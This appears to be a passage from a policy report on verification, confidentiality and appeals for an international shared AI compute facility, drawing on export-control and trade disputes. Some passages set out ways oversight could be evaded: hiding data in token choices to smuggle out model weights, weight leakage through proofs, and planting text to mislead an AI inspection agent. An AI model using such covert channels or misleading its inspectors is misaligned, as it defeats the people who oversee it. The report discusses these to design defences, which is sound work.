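Confidential computing can also let the office test material that its staff never see. The applicant and the office first read and approve a checking program. Each then verifies that a sealed machine is running that program and sends it encrypted files. The program checks the applicant's data or model against the office's tests, releases only "pass" or "fail", and erases the rest. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

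A pass-or-fail result gives one bit of information. The protein model's weights come to about 5 x 10^10 bits, so nobody could steal them through a thousand tests. But a single bit can be valuable, such as one that reveals whether the data include a certain patient or whether the code uses a method that a competitor is developing. The applicant should be able to limit the number and kinds of tests, but it should not see the exact tests, since it could then train the model to pass them.

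A sealed machine can also confirm that a model was trained with approved data and code. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on H100s that fingerprints a dataset as the training program reads it, in any order. The system then signs a statement linking the data, the program and the resulting model. It slowed common operations by less than 11 percent. The review board could use this to enforce an approval that covers only one dataset, without keeping a copy of the data. Someone would still have to decide beforehand that the dataset was acceptable.

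Keyword searches are too crude to make that decision about data from a virology laboratory. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might do more flexible testing inside the sealed machine. An agent could read all the files, and the facility could erase it afterwards, which it cannot do with a human expert. But an applicant might plant text in the data to mislead the agent, so a specialist would still need to read a sample.

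### Commitments and proofs

The office can also leave evidence unopened unless a dispute arises. The applicant runs its files through a hash function, which turns each file into a short string of characters, and gives the office the strings. Changing one letter of a file would change its string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. If someone later accuses the applicant of using forbidden data, the applicant hands the files to an arbitrator, who hashes them again and compares the results with the strings the office holds. The office should treat a refusal to hand over the files, or a claim to have lost them, as a failed check.

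Such commitments take almost no time to make. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to every intermediate number in a model's calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and checking a sample of those numbers in about 12 milliseconds. A full cryptographic proof for a model with 7 billion parameters took 388 seconds. However, a sample can miss a small change. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a compromise in which anyone can rerun randomly chosen parts of a calculation, and a full proof is the last resort in a dispute.

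A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a calculation is true and reveals nothing else. The applicant commits to its weights, expresses the calculation as a very long list of equations, and produces a file that will almost certainly fail the office's check unless every equation holds. The office could then be sure that a particular secret model gave a particular answer, without trusting any of the hardware.

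Proving what a model did still takes much longer than running it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured a ratio of 249 to 341 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reduced the ratio to between 41 and 50 for models with about 30 billion parameters, although the comparison was with different software. At that ratio, a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. A service that answered a million questions a day would issue that many in half an hour. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, although Solberg notes that one commitment can serve only 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without such a limit.

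Training is harder to prove, because every step adds more equations. For fine-tuning with a small adapter, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, so a job of 10,000 steps would need 47 to 87 hours. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model and suggest that the applicant instead prove the finished model's score on a test. The applicant commits to the weights before the auditor picks the test questions, so it cannot adjust the model to suit them. The main operations took 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion parameters.

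The office could use this method to check how often a secret model refuses dangerous requests, but running the same test in a sealed machine would usually be quicker. Proofs are worth the extra time when one side has good reason to distrust the chips.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (June 2026) propose the most ambitious use of commitments in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their scheme puts a device on every cable between a data centre's chips and the outside world. It assumes that the operator and the inspectors distrust each other, and it gives the inspectors only hashes.

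The device first overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers that both sides helped generate. It releases packets on a fixed schedule so that nobody can signal through their timing. It also hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the inspectors. Passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a cable, let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so neither has to trust a processor that the other could have tampered with.

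The operator keeps the original data. An inspector can later pick any hash and demand the inputs and outputs behind it. The operator sends them to a separate, secure facility, which reruns the job and checks that the result produces the same hash. If the operator had misreported 0.1 percent of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. After enough checks, the inspector can be fairly confident that the chips had no time left for hidden work.

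The scheme does not establish whether the declared work was allowed. It would also miss a secret radio link, or hidden work whose results never leave. The largest remaining leak is in the wording of a model's answers. Because two runs of a model can differ slightly, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token even if inspectors reran everything. If all 10,000 chips in the imaginary facility answered questions at 2,000 tokens a second, that would be

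10,000 x 2,000 x 0.1 = 2 million bits per second,

enough to smuggle out a 70-billion-parameter model in six and a half days. Software that gives exactly the same answer each time would close most of this gap. Nobody has yet built the device, but most of its parts are already on sale.

In a pool, the office would be the operator and the member states would be the inspectors. The hashes would help show that staff had not run a secret job for one government. But the original data would belong to the applicants, and a year's archive would be a tempting target. The device can also hash encrypted traffic, so applicants could keep the keys and the office would hold only files it cannot read. The disks for a year would cost about €2.3 million, a figure scaled down from the paper's worst case.

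### The more the office hides, the less it can check

Confidential computing protects an applicant from the staff who are supposed to check its job. Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia's confidential mode disables detailed profiling and restricts fine-grained timing because both can leak secrets. They could still record how busy the chips were and how much power they drew. But in a facility, those readings might have to pass through the applicant's sealed machine, where the applicant could falsify them. Staff would then depend on the probes on the power cables, and would need new sample recordings because encryption changes the timing of a job's activity.

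The office could put its checks inside the sealed machine. It would publish an approved training program that counts FLOP, accepts only approved starting models and runs no other code. Attestation would show that this program was running, while the applicant's data stayed hidden. The ministry and the crop company could probably both work this way, because they use standard training methods. A company with a secret training method would have to let someone read its code instead.

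How much applicants can keep secret should depend on how dangerous their workload is. Anyone fine-tuning a public model on harmless data with the approved program could have full encryption. For a closed model or pathogen data, the office should insist on seeing more and deny access to the chips to applicants who refuse.

Even readings with no content can reveal a model's design. Suppose a job on 100 chips updates its weights every ten seconds, and between updates each chip sends 28 gigabytes to the others. Encryption hides what the chips send but not how much. In a common training method, each chip sends a two-byte correction for every weight about twice, so the model has

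28 x 10^9 / (2 x 2) = 7 billion parameters.

At 40 percent efficiency, the chips do 4 x 10^17 FLOP between updates. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so the model processes 9.5 million tokens per update, or about 820 billion in ten days. A competitor who saw the readings would therefore know the model's size and how much text it was trained on, which companies often keep secret. Staff should see only a verdict that software produces from the readings, and the software should delete the readings after a month unless there has been an alarm.

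### Rules for the people who look

A person will need to read some files. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would have supervised access to a large run's data, with logging suited to the data's sensitivity and safeguards against copying, and could not take data or storage devices out of the building. But the treaty's technical body would also share information about declared runs with the United States and China, so these safeguards would not keep an applicant's plans from the two governments most able to exploit them. A pool should tell governments only the run's size, its general purpose and the office's verdict.

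The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has handled industrial secrets for decades, and its statute forbids staff to disclose any they learn on duty. Under its standard safeguards agreement, it may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and a state can keep especially sensitive designs on its own premises and have inspectors read them there. The pool could copy this with a reading room where two employees from different states open files together, without phones. Despite the IAEA's rules, its restricted reports on Iran have often reached news agencies soon after member governments received them. Memory is also a greater risk with AI, because a researcher can remember a training method that takes ten lines of code, while an inspector could not build an enrichment plant from memory after walking through one.

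Staff contracts should require secrecy after employment ends and bar reviewers from working for an applicant's competitors for, say, two years. These terms are hard to enforce because international organisations and their staff usually have immunity from national courts. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspection body is not liable when its employees breach confidentiality.

A company would be unwise to lend a valuable model on those terms. The members could instead accept binding arbitration, pay into a compensation fund, and agree to lift the immunity of any employee who steals. Since only the facility has the access logs, it should have to show that a leak came from somewhere else. If a member government ordered the theft, it would be unlikely to prosecute its own agent, but the arbitrators could order the other members to cut that government's computing time until it repaid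 the fund.

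## Telling a safety refusal from a commercial one

The more the facility keeps secret, the harder it is for outsiders to check why the office refused a project. Suppose a Brazilian start-up wants to train a general language model in Portuguese with 8 x 10^23 FLOP, which would take the whole facility a little over two days. That is three times the updated ceiling, so the office refuses. Brazil complains that the ceiling protects American and Chinese companies, which already sell models trained with up to 2,000 times the permitted computation. The office replies that a useful and even profitable model can still be dangerous.

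Both could be right, since the ceiling might prevent a dangerous model and also leave the Brazilian market to foreign companies. Governments have had this argument about other technologies, and records of those disputes show which questions were productive.

### A rocket engine for India

In the 1980s the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted to launch two-tonne communications satellites into an orbit 36,000 kilometres up. It needed a cryogenic engine, which burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, Japan refused to share its engine, talks about an American one failed, and France asked for 10 billion rupees. In January 1991 the Soviet agency Glavkosmos agreed to supply two rocket stages and the technology to make more for 2.35 billion rupees.

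The parties disagreed about who else had bid. ISRO's chairman, U. R. Rao, said an American company, General Dynamics, had wanted three times the Soviet price. The US State Department said General Dynamics had itself decided not to pursue the sale, according to a press report reprinted by Sikh Heritage Education. Rao also said he had turned down a French offer as too expensive, but the French manufacturer said it had made no offer because its government had refused permission (Sikh Heritage Education (1992)). Rao's account would mean that the Western objections came from countries whose companies had lost on price, while the French company's would mean that at least one Western government had applied the same rule to its own industry.

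The rule was the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a set of export guidelines that the United States and six allies adopted in 1987. It set a strong presumption against exporting rocket engines with a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) of 1.1 million newton-seconds or more. The Soviet stage carried about 12 tonnes of propellant, and a kilogram of hydrogen and oxygen gives roughly 4,500 newton-seconds:

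12,000 x 4,500 = 54 million newton-seconds,

or 49 times the limit. MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* states that the rules are "not designed to impede national space programs", but only if those programmes could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. Neither India nor the Soviet Union was a member. However, two months before they signed the contract, the United States had changed its law to punish such sales. An ISRO official, S. Chandrashekhar, thought the deal "clearly violated" the guidelines, but his colleagues would not listen (The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026)).

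In May 1992 the United States barred ISRO and Glavkosmos from American licensed exports, imports and government contracts for two years. According to the State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992), all members of the regime had found the sale inconsistent with the guidelines.

India and Russia answered that nobody would use such an engine in a weapon, because preparing and fuelling it could take three months. Sixty scientists, many of them American, agreed and noted that no country had ever put a hydrogen engine in a ballistic missile (India Environment Portal, *Russia's selfish volte face*, 1993). Congress's Office of Technology Assessment explained in *Domestic Impact and Proliferation Concerns* (1995) that Washington worried less about the engines than about the technology for making them, some of which could help with long-range missiles. The Americans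 also had reason to be suspicious, because the first stage of India's Agni missile, tested in 1989, came from a civilian satellite launcher.

Many Russians saw American opposition to the rocket deal with India as protectionism. *Moscow News* blamed "a US aerospace lobby that does not want to lose jobs", according to The Independent's *Relations soured by row over rockets*. In July 1993 Russian negotiators agreed to deliver finished engines to India but withhold the remaining technology, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* reported. In return, Russia gained access to the commercial launch market and a part in the American space station. Yuri Koptev, Russia's lead negotiator, told a parliamentary hearing that the cancellation would also remove a potential competitor to both countries. He expected about $600 million from cooperating with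 the Americans, against $350 million from India. These figures explain why Russia gave in, but they are weak evidence of American motives.

Zaborsky (2000), in *Economics vs. Nonproliferation*, offers better evidence. He found that the quotas on how many American satellites Russia, China and Ukraine could launch had always served both business and security aims. The wording of the agreements suggests that business came first, since Russia could launch only nine satellites into high orbit by 2000, at prices within 7.5 percent of Western ones. But if the US government had cared only about protecting its rocket makers, it would probably not have offered Russia a share of their market. The rocket makers had opposed letting these competitors in at all, and feared that the government was sacrificing them to its security goals.

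India received seven finished stages and first flew one in 2001, but it did not fly its own engine successfully until January 2014. ISRO had estimated that development would take six years with imported technology and 15 without it, so the refusal probably explains only part of the delay. *Delayed Technology Transfer to Developing Countries in Strategic Sectors* (Prasad, Jishnu K and Girish Kumar R, 2024) calls the regime an elite club for the United States and its allies. India joined it in 2016, with American support.

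### Nuclear plants in the 1970s

The same dispute had already arisen over nuclear enrichment and reprocessing plants. Enrichment raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Either can supply material for a power station or a bomb. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. It names no particular technology. Buyers took it to cover enrichment and reprocessing, while suppliers thought it left them free to decline a sale.

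In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A year later West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The American company Westinghouse was building Brazil's first reactor and had hoped for more orders, so many Germans thought Washington objected to the deal because of the lost business. The Americans answered that they did not let their own companies export enrichment or reprocessing plants either.

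Brazil could not rely on Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it had not joined. South Korea had joined but gave up a French reprocessing plant in 1976 under American pressure. The main suppliers, meeting in London, agreed to use restraint in selling these plants and published their guidelines in 1978. The buyers had no vote and complained that countries that already had the technology were deciding who else could have it.

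President Carter gave the Americans a stronger answer in April 1977, when he indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States. American companies had spent heavily on a plant in South Carolina that would now stand idle. But Carter also planned to expand American enrichment, partly to supply foreign customers who would have no plants of their own. Later that year he agreed to let Japan start up a reprocessing plant. His defence was that countries such as Japan already had plants and lacked other fuels, though South Korea was also short of fuel.

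Brazil has finished only one of its eight German reactors, and the German enrichment process was a commercial failure. Brazil's military meanwhile ran a secret enrichment programme, which the government revealed in 1987. The American suspicion had therefore been reasonable, even though Westinghouse stood to gain from it.

### Charges against AI companies

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state laws that hurt start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration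 in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. He said the company had supported an exemption for smaller firms in California's SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

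The charge of commercial motive is weak for SB 53, because the law's costs fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals. It would be stronger against a cap on the size of training runs that stops newcomers from training large models but lets existing large models stay on sale. Even then, the effect would not prove a commercial motive. Scher and colleagues, who proposed such a cap, work for a non-profit that sells no AI.

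The dispute returned in August 2026, this time over who should have access to very powerful AI. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that Anthropic wanted only itself and the US government to decide. He also said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Amodei responded in a public post, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Second-hand reports of a company's ambitions do not help anyone judge whether a particular restriction is justified.

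Two earlier refusals are more useful because the company gave its reasons. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models for an openly commercial reason, saying that OpenAI had broken terms that forbid customers to build competing products. OpenAI replied that developers routinely test one another's models, partly for safety. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and benchmarking.

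A month later Anthropic barred companies that were more than half owned by Chinese groups. It gave both a security reason and a competitive one. The companies might help China's military and intelligence services, and they might copy its models and compete with American companies. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue. That loss supports the security reason, although a company might also give up that much revenue to keep its methods from rivals.

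A company that lends the facility a closed model may likewise want to keep competitors from fine-tuning it. The members could accept that restriction as a condition of the loan. But the office should tell refused applicants that the lender imposed the restriction, and never present it as a safety decision.

### What trade law can decide

For decades, trade tribunals have had to decide whether restrictions defended as protective measures are really protectionist. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) allows states to restrict trade for purposes such as protecting life and health. A tribunal first asks whether the measure is necessary, partly by checking whether a milder one would work as well. It then asks whether the state applied the measure in a way that discriminates unjustifiably between countries in the same situation, or that amounts to a "disguised restriction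 on international trade".

Brazil passed the first test but failed the second in a case about retreaded tyres. It had banned imports of these tyres because they soon become waste, and piles of waste tyres catch fire and breed mosquitoes that carry dengue. In 2007 the appeal judges of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accepted that the ban could be necessary. But Brazil still admitted retreaded tyres from its South American trading partners, and its courts had let local companies import used tyres for retreading, even though those tyres breed mosquitoes too. So the judges could rule against Brazil without deciding what its officials had privately wanted.

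Security claims get a lighter review. GATT's Article XXI lets a state take action that "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including war. In 1975 Sweden used the article to limit shoe imports, arguing that it would need its own shoe factories in an emergency.

A WTO panel first ruled on Article XXI in 2019, in a case against Russia. From January 2016, Russia had closed the direct road and rail routes that Ukrainian goods used to reach Kazakhstan (WTO's *Russia* (2019)). Russia argued that the panel could only note that Russia had invoked the article. According to the Canadian Bar Association, the United States also thought each state should judge its own security needs, while Canada said a state must at least act in good faith.

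The panel decided for itself that there was an emergency in relations between the two countries and that Russia had acted during it. It let Russia define its own security interests and choose its measures, provided that Russia acted in good faith and the measures were plausibly linked to those interests, and Russia won. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the Political from the Economic*, note that states still do not have the sole say over security exceptions under the ruling. However, a plausibility test will catch only crude pretexts, and a powerful state may ignore the result. IELP Blog's *The Russia* (2019) doubted that the United States would obey a ruling against its steel tariffs. When panels ruled against the tariffs in December 2022, the United States refused to change them.

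These rules would not bind the office, because the facility is not a WTO member and GATT covers goods, not services such as computing time. A separate agreement on services has similar exceptions. The members could still write the tests into the facility's charter. The Article XX test suits the office's own refusals, because the office would have to show that each refusal was necessary and that it treated similar projects alike. Under an Article XXI test, a large member could block a rival's project by giving a plausible security reason. Under either test, the members would still have to decide how much danger to accept.

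### Questions for the office

Trade tribunals and the earlier disputes suggest five questions to ask about any refusal that an applicant calls commercial. The answers are facts that both sides can check, though they do not prove a motive.

One sign of a safety refusal is that the office published the criterion before the applicant applied. The missile guidelines were four years old when India signed its contract, so India could not claim to be surprised by them. A published rule can still favour someone, for instance if a member proposed a limit just above what its own companies needed. The record should therefore show who proposed each number and why. If the review board adds a new danger to its list, it should apply the change to every project in the queue on the same day.

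The second question is whether the rule binds companies that are already ahead, including their work outside the facility. Suppose the board stops the South African institute from designing new flu proteins while an American company does the same thing in its own data centre. The refusal may still be right, since a second dangerous model adds to the risk. But it would be hard to defend to South Africa, and the United States would have to explain why it permits the work at home. The office should ask every member what its national law allows and attach the answers to the file. It should also check that nobody else gets approval for a project it has just refused. Members of the missile regime similarly share information about denied exports so that no other supplier gains commercially (NTI).

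A milder condition may also be enough. In the rocket case, the final settlement gave India engines without the means to make them, and the United States could have proposed that before it imposed sanctions. The Brazilian start-up could fine-tune a hosted 70-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of Portuguese text. That would take

6 x (7 x 10^10) x 10^11 = 4.2 x 10^22 FLOP,

which is less than half the limit for further training. The start-up would get its product, but it would depend on the model's owner, as India depended on Russian stages for years. A milder condition can therefore suit the leading companies better than a refusal. If the office offers hosted models as a substitute, it should first get their owners to agree to fixed prices and to give notice before withdrawing them.

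Staff should next list who gains and who loses from the refusal. Almost every safety rule helps somebody, so a gain is only a reason to look more closely. In this case, they would list the companies that sell Portuguese language models and check whether anyone connected with them had worked on the decision. If the refusing side also loses by the refusal, as it did with Carter's decision, that counts in its favour.

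Finally, the office should compare refusal rates between states for similar projects. Overall rates can mislead:

| | Ordinary projects refused | Virus projects refused | All projects refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 9 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 14 of 100 |
| State B | 4 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 34 of 100 |

State B's applicants are refused more than twice as often because State B sends more virus projects. The office treats both states the same within each group. Overall refusal rates can also be equal when the office treats the states differently within groups.

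The most dangerous projects will be too few for statistics. Suppose two states each send the board five virus projects and it refuses four of the ten. Even if it chose the four at random, at least three would come from State B with a probability of

55 / 210 = 0.26.

For these cases, the office could give an outside specialist the project description without the applicant's name or country and compare the specialist's verdict with its own. The specialist could judge only the project, because checking the users requires their names.

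### Who should judge

Russia and the United States also argued about this. In May 1992 a senior Russian minister suggested that "international neutral expertise" should settle whether the engine sale was allowed. An American embassy spokesman took that to mean the 18 members of the missile regime (*Indo-Russian Space Deal Draws US Ire*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1992). Those members had made the rules, and several had companies that sold rockets or launches.

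| Judge | Advantage | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| the office's technical staff | they know the project and can answer within days | they defend their own decision, and fear blame for an accident more than for a lost business |
| a board of member states | governments are more likely to obey it | members protect their own companies and trade votes |
| outside experts | they can judge the danger and test milder conditions | many have worked for leading AI companies or campaigned for strict limits |
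| a court | it must give reasons and can compel both sides to produce documents | it tends to defer to governments on security, and may give more weight to tidy procedure than to technical danger |

A court is also slow. Ukraine waited more than two and a half years for its ruling, and the start-up's model would be out of date after a wait that long. Experts are quicker, but they may not agree. From 1977 to 1980, specialists from dozens of countries studied whether some ways of making nuclear fuel were safer from misuse than others, and could not produce a ranking that would hold everywhere.

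The members should divide the work. Outside experts would decide whether the danger is real and whether a milder condition would control it. They would follow the review board's rules on conflicts of interest, and at least one should come from a country with no leading AI company. A legally trained arbitrator would decide whether the office published its rule in time, applied it equally and kept people with a stake in the outcome away from the file. The arbitrator could do this quickly because the office would already have the dates, voting records and comparable cases.

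Member states would write the general rules but have no vote on individual applicants. When they set the ceiling, they should decide openly how much danger to accept and how much business to give up for safety, because these are political choices. If Brazil thinks the ceiling is too low, it should argue for a higher one before its start-up applies.

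## Refusals, reasons and appeals

If the screening office thinks the Brazilian start-up's Portuguese model is too large, sending a one-line refusal would be unfair. The start-up needs a chance to point out mistakes before the decision is final, and someone outside the office has to be able to correct any that remain.

| Part of a fair refusal | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| notice before the decision | a slip in the FLOP estimate becomes a refusal on the start-up's record |
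| reasons tied to a published criterion | the start-up cannot tell whether to shrink the model or give up |
| a chance to answer or amend | the office turns down a project that needed one change |
| a deadline | the office can end a project by never deciding |
| an independent appeal | the people who made the mistake decide whether it was one |
| a remedy | the start-up wins and gets only an apology |

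### Notice and appeal in American export licensing

American export officials have to warn a company by letter before they refuse it a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Denial of license applications* requires the letter to give the legal basis, the considerations behind the decision, any changes that would make BIS reconsider, the name of an official to talk to, and how to appeal. The company has 20 days to respond. The refusal becomes final unless BIS tells the company by the 45th day that the decision has changed. BIS can also pause the processing time for an application while it negotiates changes with the company.

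The office could copy this letter. Its own letter would cite the updated ceiling of 2.7 x 10^23 FLOP, show how staff arrived at 8 x 10^23, and suggest fine-tuning a hosted model instead. If staff had counted every parameter, but the model used only a third of them for each token, the true figure would be 2.67 x 10^23, just below the ceiling. The start-up could point out the error within a day.

If experts have assessed a project, the applicant should also see what they wrote. A British public computing programme sends applicants the reviewers' comments unedited but without the reviewers' names, according to *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*.

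The American appeal is weaker than the notice. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, it goes to the Under Secretary who heads the same bureau. The company has 45 days to file, and the Under Secretary must answer in writing "within a reasonable time", after which the decision is final. The refusal stands during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it. Companies cannot use this appeal to get off the Entity List. A company that took all the time allowed would file 90 days after the first letter, and in that time the whole facility could complete more than 100 runs as large as the ceiling.

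The office must be able to stop a suspicious job before giving notice, but it should send its reasons within a day. BIS can similarly seek a temporary ban without hearing the other side, to prevent an imminent violation, according to eCFR's *Temporary denials*.

### A dispute at EuroHPC

In August 2022 EuroHPC rejected a grant proposal from 11 organisations that wanted to simulate the human body on very large supercomputers. The proposal scored 8 out of 15 and needed 10. The group asked for a review in September, and EuroHPC rejected the request the following April. Three of the 11 then sued. The EU's General Court (2026) dismissed their case in February 2026, almost three and a half years after the proposal was rejected. The dispute was about grant funding, but a group refused computing time could face similar delays.

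EuroHPC's review could consider only whether the evaluators had followed the procedure. The EU's online manual said applicants could also raise factual errors, but the General Court held that a manual cannot widen what the regulation allows. The court itself did look at the evaluators' judgement, but would have overturned it only if it had been implausible. Eureka's *Eurostars redress procedure guidelines* (2026), for a programme that funds research by small companies, also rule out challenges to the experts' judgement.

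Limiting appeals to procedure makes sense when experts are ranking proposals by excellence and there isn't enough money to fund them all. It suits a shared compute facility badly, because the main question in a refusal may be whether a model could really help someone design a virus. A procedural review would uphold a wrong refusal if it was issued on time and well documented.

The group also complained that EuroHPC had treated similar proposals more favourably. It lost this argument partly because it had not shown that the winning proposals were comparable to its own, although EuroHPC had refused to release them. In a pool, the people hearing an appeal should obtain the comparable files themselves, since the applicant cannot.

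### The UN Ombudsperson

The UN Security Council keeps a sanctions list of people and groups that it links to ISIL and Al-Qaida, and every state must freeze their assets. In October 2001 it listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, without showing him the evidence. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the European measure that froze his money, because nobody had told him the grounds or heard his reply. Under pressure from this and similar cases, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson in December 2009.

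The Ombudsperson questions governments, interviews the petitioner and recommends whether the petitioner's name should stay on the sanctions list. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless all 15 members of the sanctions committee vote to keep the name on the list or one of them takes the case to the full Security Council. Kadi came off the list in October 2012, after 11 years.

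The Office of the Ombudsperson (2024) had accepted 111 petitions by September 2024, about eight a year. More than two-thirds of the decided cases have ended in removal from the sanctions list. This may mean that many listings were wrong or out of date, or that people with weak cases rarely apply. The sanctions committee still acts on the Ombudsperson's reports and removed another name in June 2025, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025). The investigation and the talks with the petitioner can take ten months before the committee starts its own review. The Ombudsperson's post was vacant for nearly a year from August 2017, which delayed pending cases.

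| | US export licence | EuroHPC grant | UN sanctions list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | the head of the same bureau | EuroHPC, then an EU court | an independent Ombudsperson |
| What the reviewer can reconsider | the whole decision | procedure; the court can also reject implausible judgements | whether the evidence still justifies the listing |
| How long it takes | no fixed limit | seven months, then almost three years | often about a year |

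The UN's voting rule may be the most useful part for a pool. Some members will not want outsiders to overrule the facility, but they might accept a rule under which a decision in the applicant's favor takes effect unless every member votes against it. The applicant's own government could then always block a reversal, although a scientist in exile might have no government willing to do so.

### When no court will hear the case

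A university that a national computing centre turns away can often ask a national court to review the decision. The immunity that would protect the shared facility's staff from lawsuits over leaked secrets would also prevent courts from reviewing the facility's refusals. States grant this immunity so that no government can use its courts to control an international organisation. Without some other forum, the start-up might find no court in Brazil or the host state that would hear its complaint.

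The leading European case on this problem concerned two British programmers. They had worked since 1977 at the European Space Agency's (ESA) operations centre in Germany, but always under contracts with outside companies. When the work ended in 1990, they argued that German law had made them ESA employees. German courts refused to hear the claim because ESA was immune.

In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation of the right to a court. The judges considered it a "material factor" whether Waite and Kennedy had "reasonable alternative means to protect effectively their rights". They thought the men did, because the European Space Agency had an independent Appeals Board, which could have decided whether they counted as staff. The men could also have sued the companies that had hired them out.

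This ruling would protect the pool's applicants less than it seems to. It interprets a European convention, and the host state may be outside Europe. Germany also accepted that the programmers' claim concerned a civil right, whereas nobody has a right to computing time unless the facility's charter creates one. European courts have also been inconsistent about requiring an alternative forum. In 2009 Belgium's highest court let a former employee sue the Western European Union, a defence organisation, because its internal appeals body was not independent enough. But in 2013 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the UN's immunity over the Srebrenica massacre, although the victims' relatives had no other forum.

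The charter should give every applicant the right to a decision under the published rules and to an appeal before an independent panel. This would also protect the facility, because a national court would have less reason to set aside the facility's immunity.

An appeal to the members' own governing board would probably not count as independent. In November 2026 EuroHPC's board approved the projects selected for its largest allocations of computing time, according to the list of decisions in EuroHPC JU's *Documents*. If a pool worked the same way, an appeal to its board would go to the people who had approved the result. The two outside experts and the arbitrator who hear appeals should have non-renewable terms and a budget that the office does not control. They also need alternates so that a vacancy does not stop every case.

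### Who may appeal

Under ESA's rules, a company with a contract can go to arbitration, but only a member state can bring a claim to the tribunal over other kinds of damage. A refused applicant has no contract yet, so under such rules it would depend on its government to bring a claim. The two programmers asked Britain and Germany to help get ESA's immunity lifted. Britain did not reply, and Germany referred them to the Appeals Board. ESA's governing council had to waive immunity if keeping it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the agency. However, the council itself decided whether those conditions were met, and it refused the waiver.

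Brazil might similarly drop the start-up's complaint in exchange for a vote on something else, so the start-up should be able to appeal in its own name. Brazil could support the appeal in writing but not withdraw it.

In a joint project, each partner should have the same right. EuroHPC argued that three members of a group of 11 could not sue without the rest, and that such suits would disrupt its work. The General Court let the three proceed because the group was not a legal entity, and said that a victory would benefit all 11. Individual users need a right of appeal too. The crop company got its chips without the radar researcher, so it has little reason to fight for his account.

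The panel could not overturn a refusal that export law requires, and the applicant may have no other body to appeal to. BIS hears appeals only against its own actions. If the office turns a Chinese company away because others are already using the 760 chips allowed without a licence, there is probably no BIS action for the company to appeal. The office should offer to apply for a licence, so that any refusal comes from BIS.

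### Evidence the applicant cannot see

The records supporting a refusal may describe how the facility's sensors work or contain another applicant's secrets. For example, a company might declare that its job is inference, and the office might end the job because power readings showed that it was training a model.

| Method | What the company gets | What it may reveal about detection |
|---|---|---|
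| a summary | enough to deny or explain the main facts | which activity the office noticed, and perhaps how |
| a cleared advocate, who reads the file but may not describe it | someone who can attack the evidence | everything, if the advocate leaks it |
| a reviewer who reads the file alone | an independent check, but no chance to answer | very little |

The summary could say that the job updated a model's weights between 2 and 5 a.m., without naming the sensor. The company could then produce the code it ran during those hours. Researchers have already published that weight updates show up in power readings, so the summary would reveal little to a cheat. The probes' locations and the alarm threshold should stay secret.

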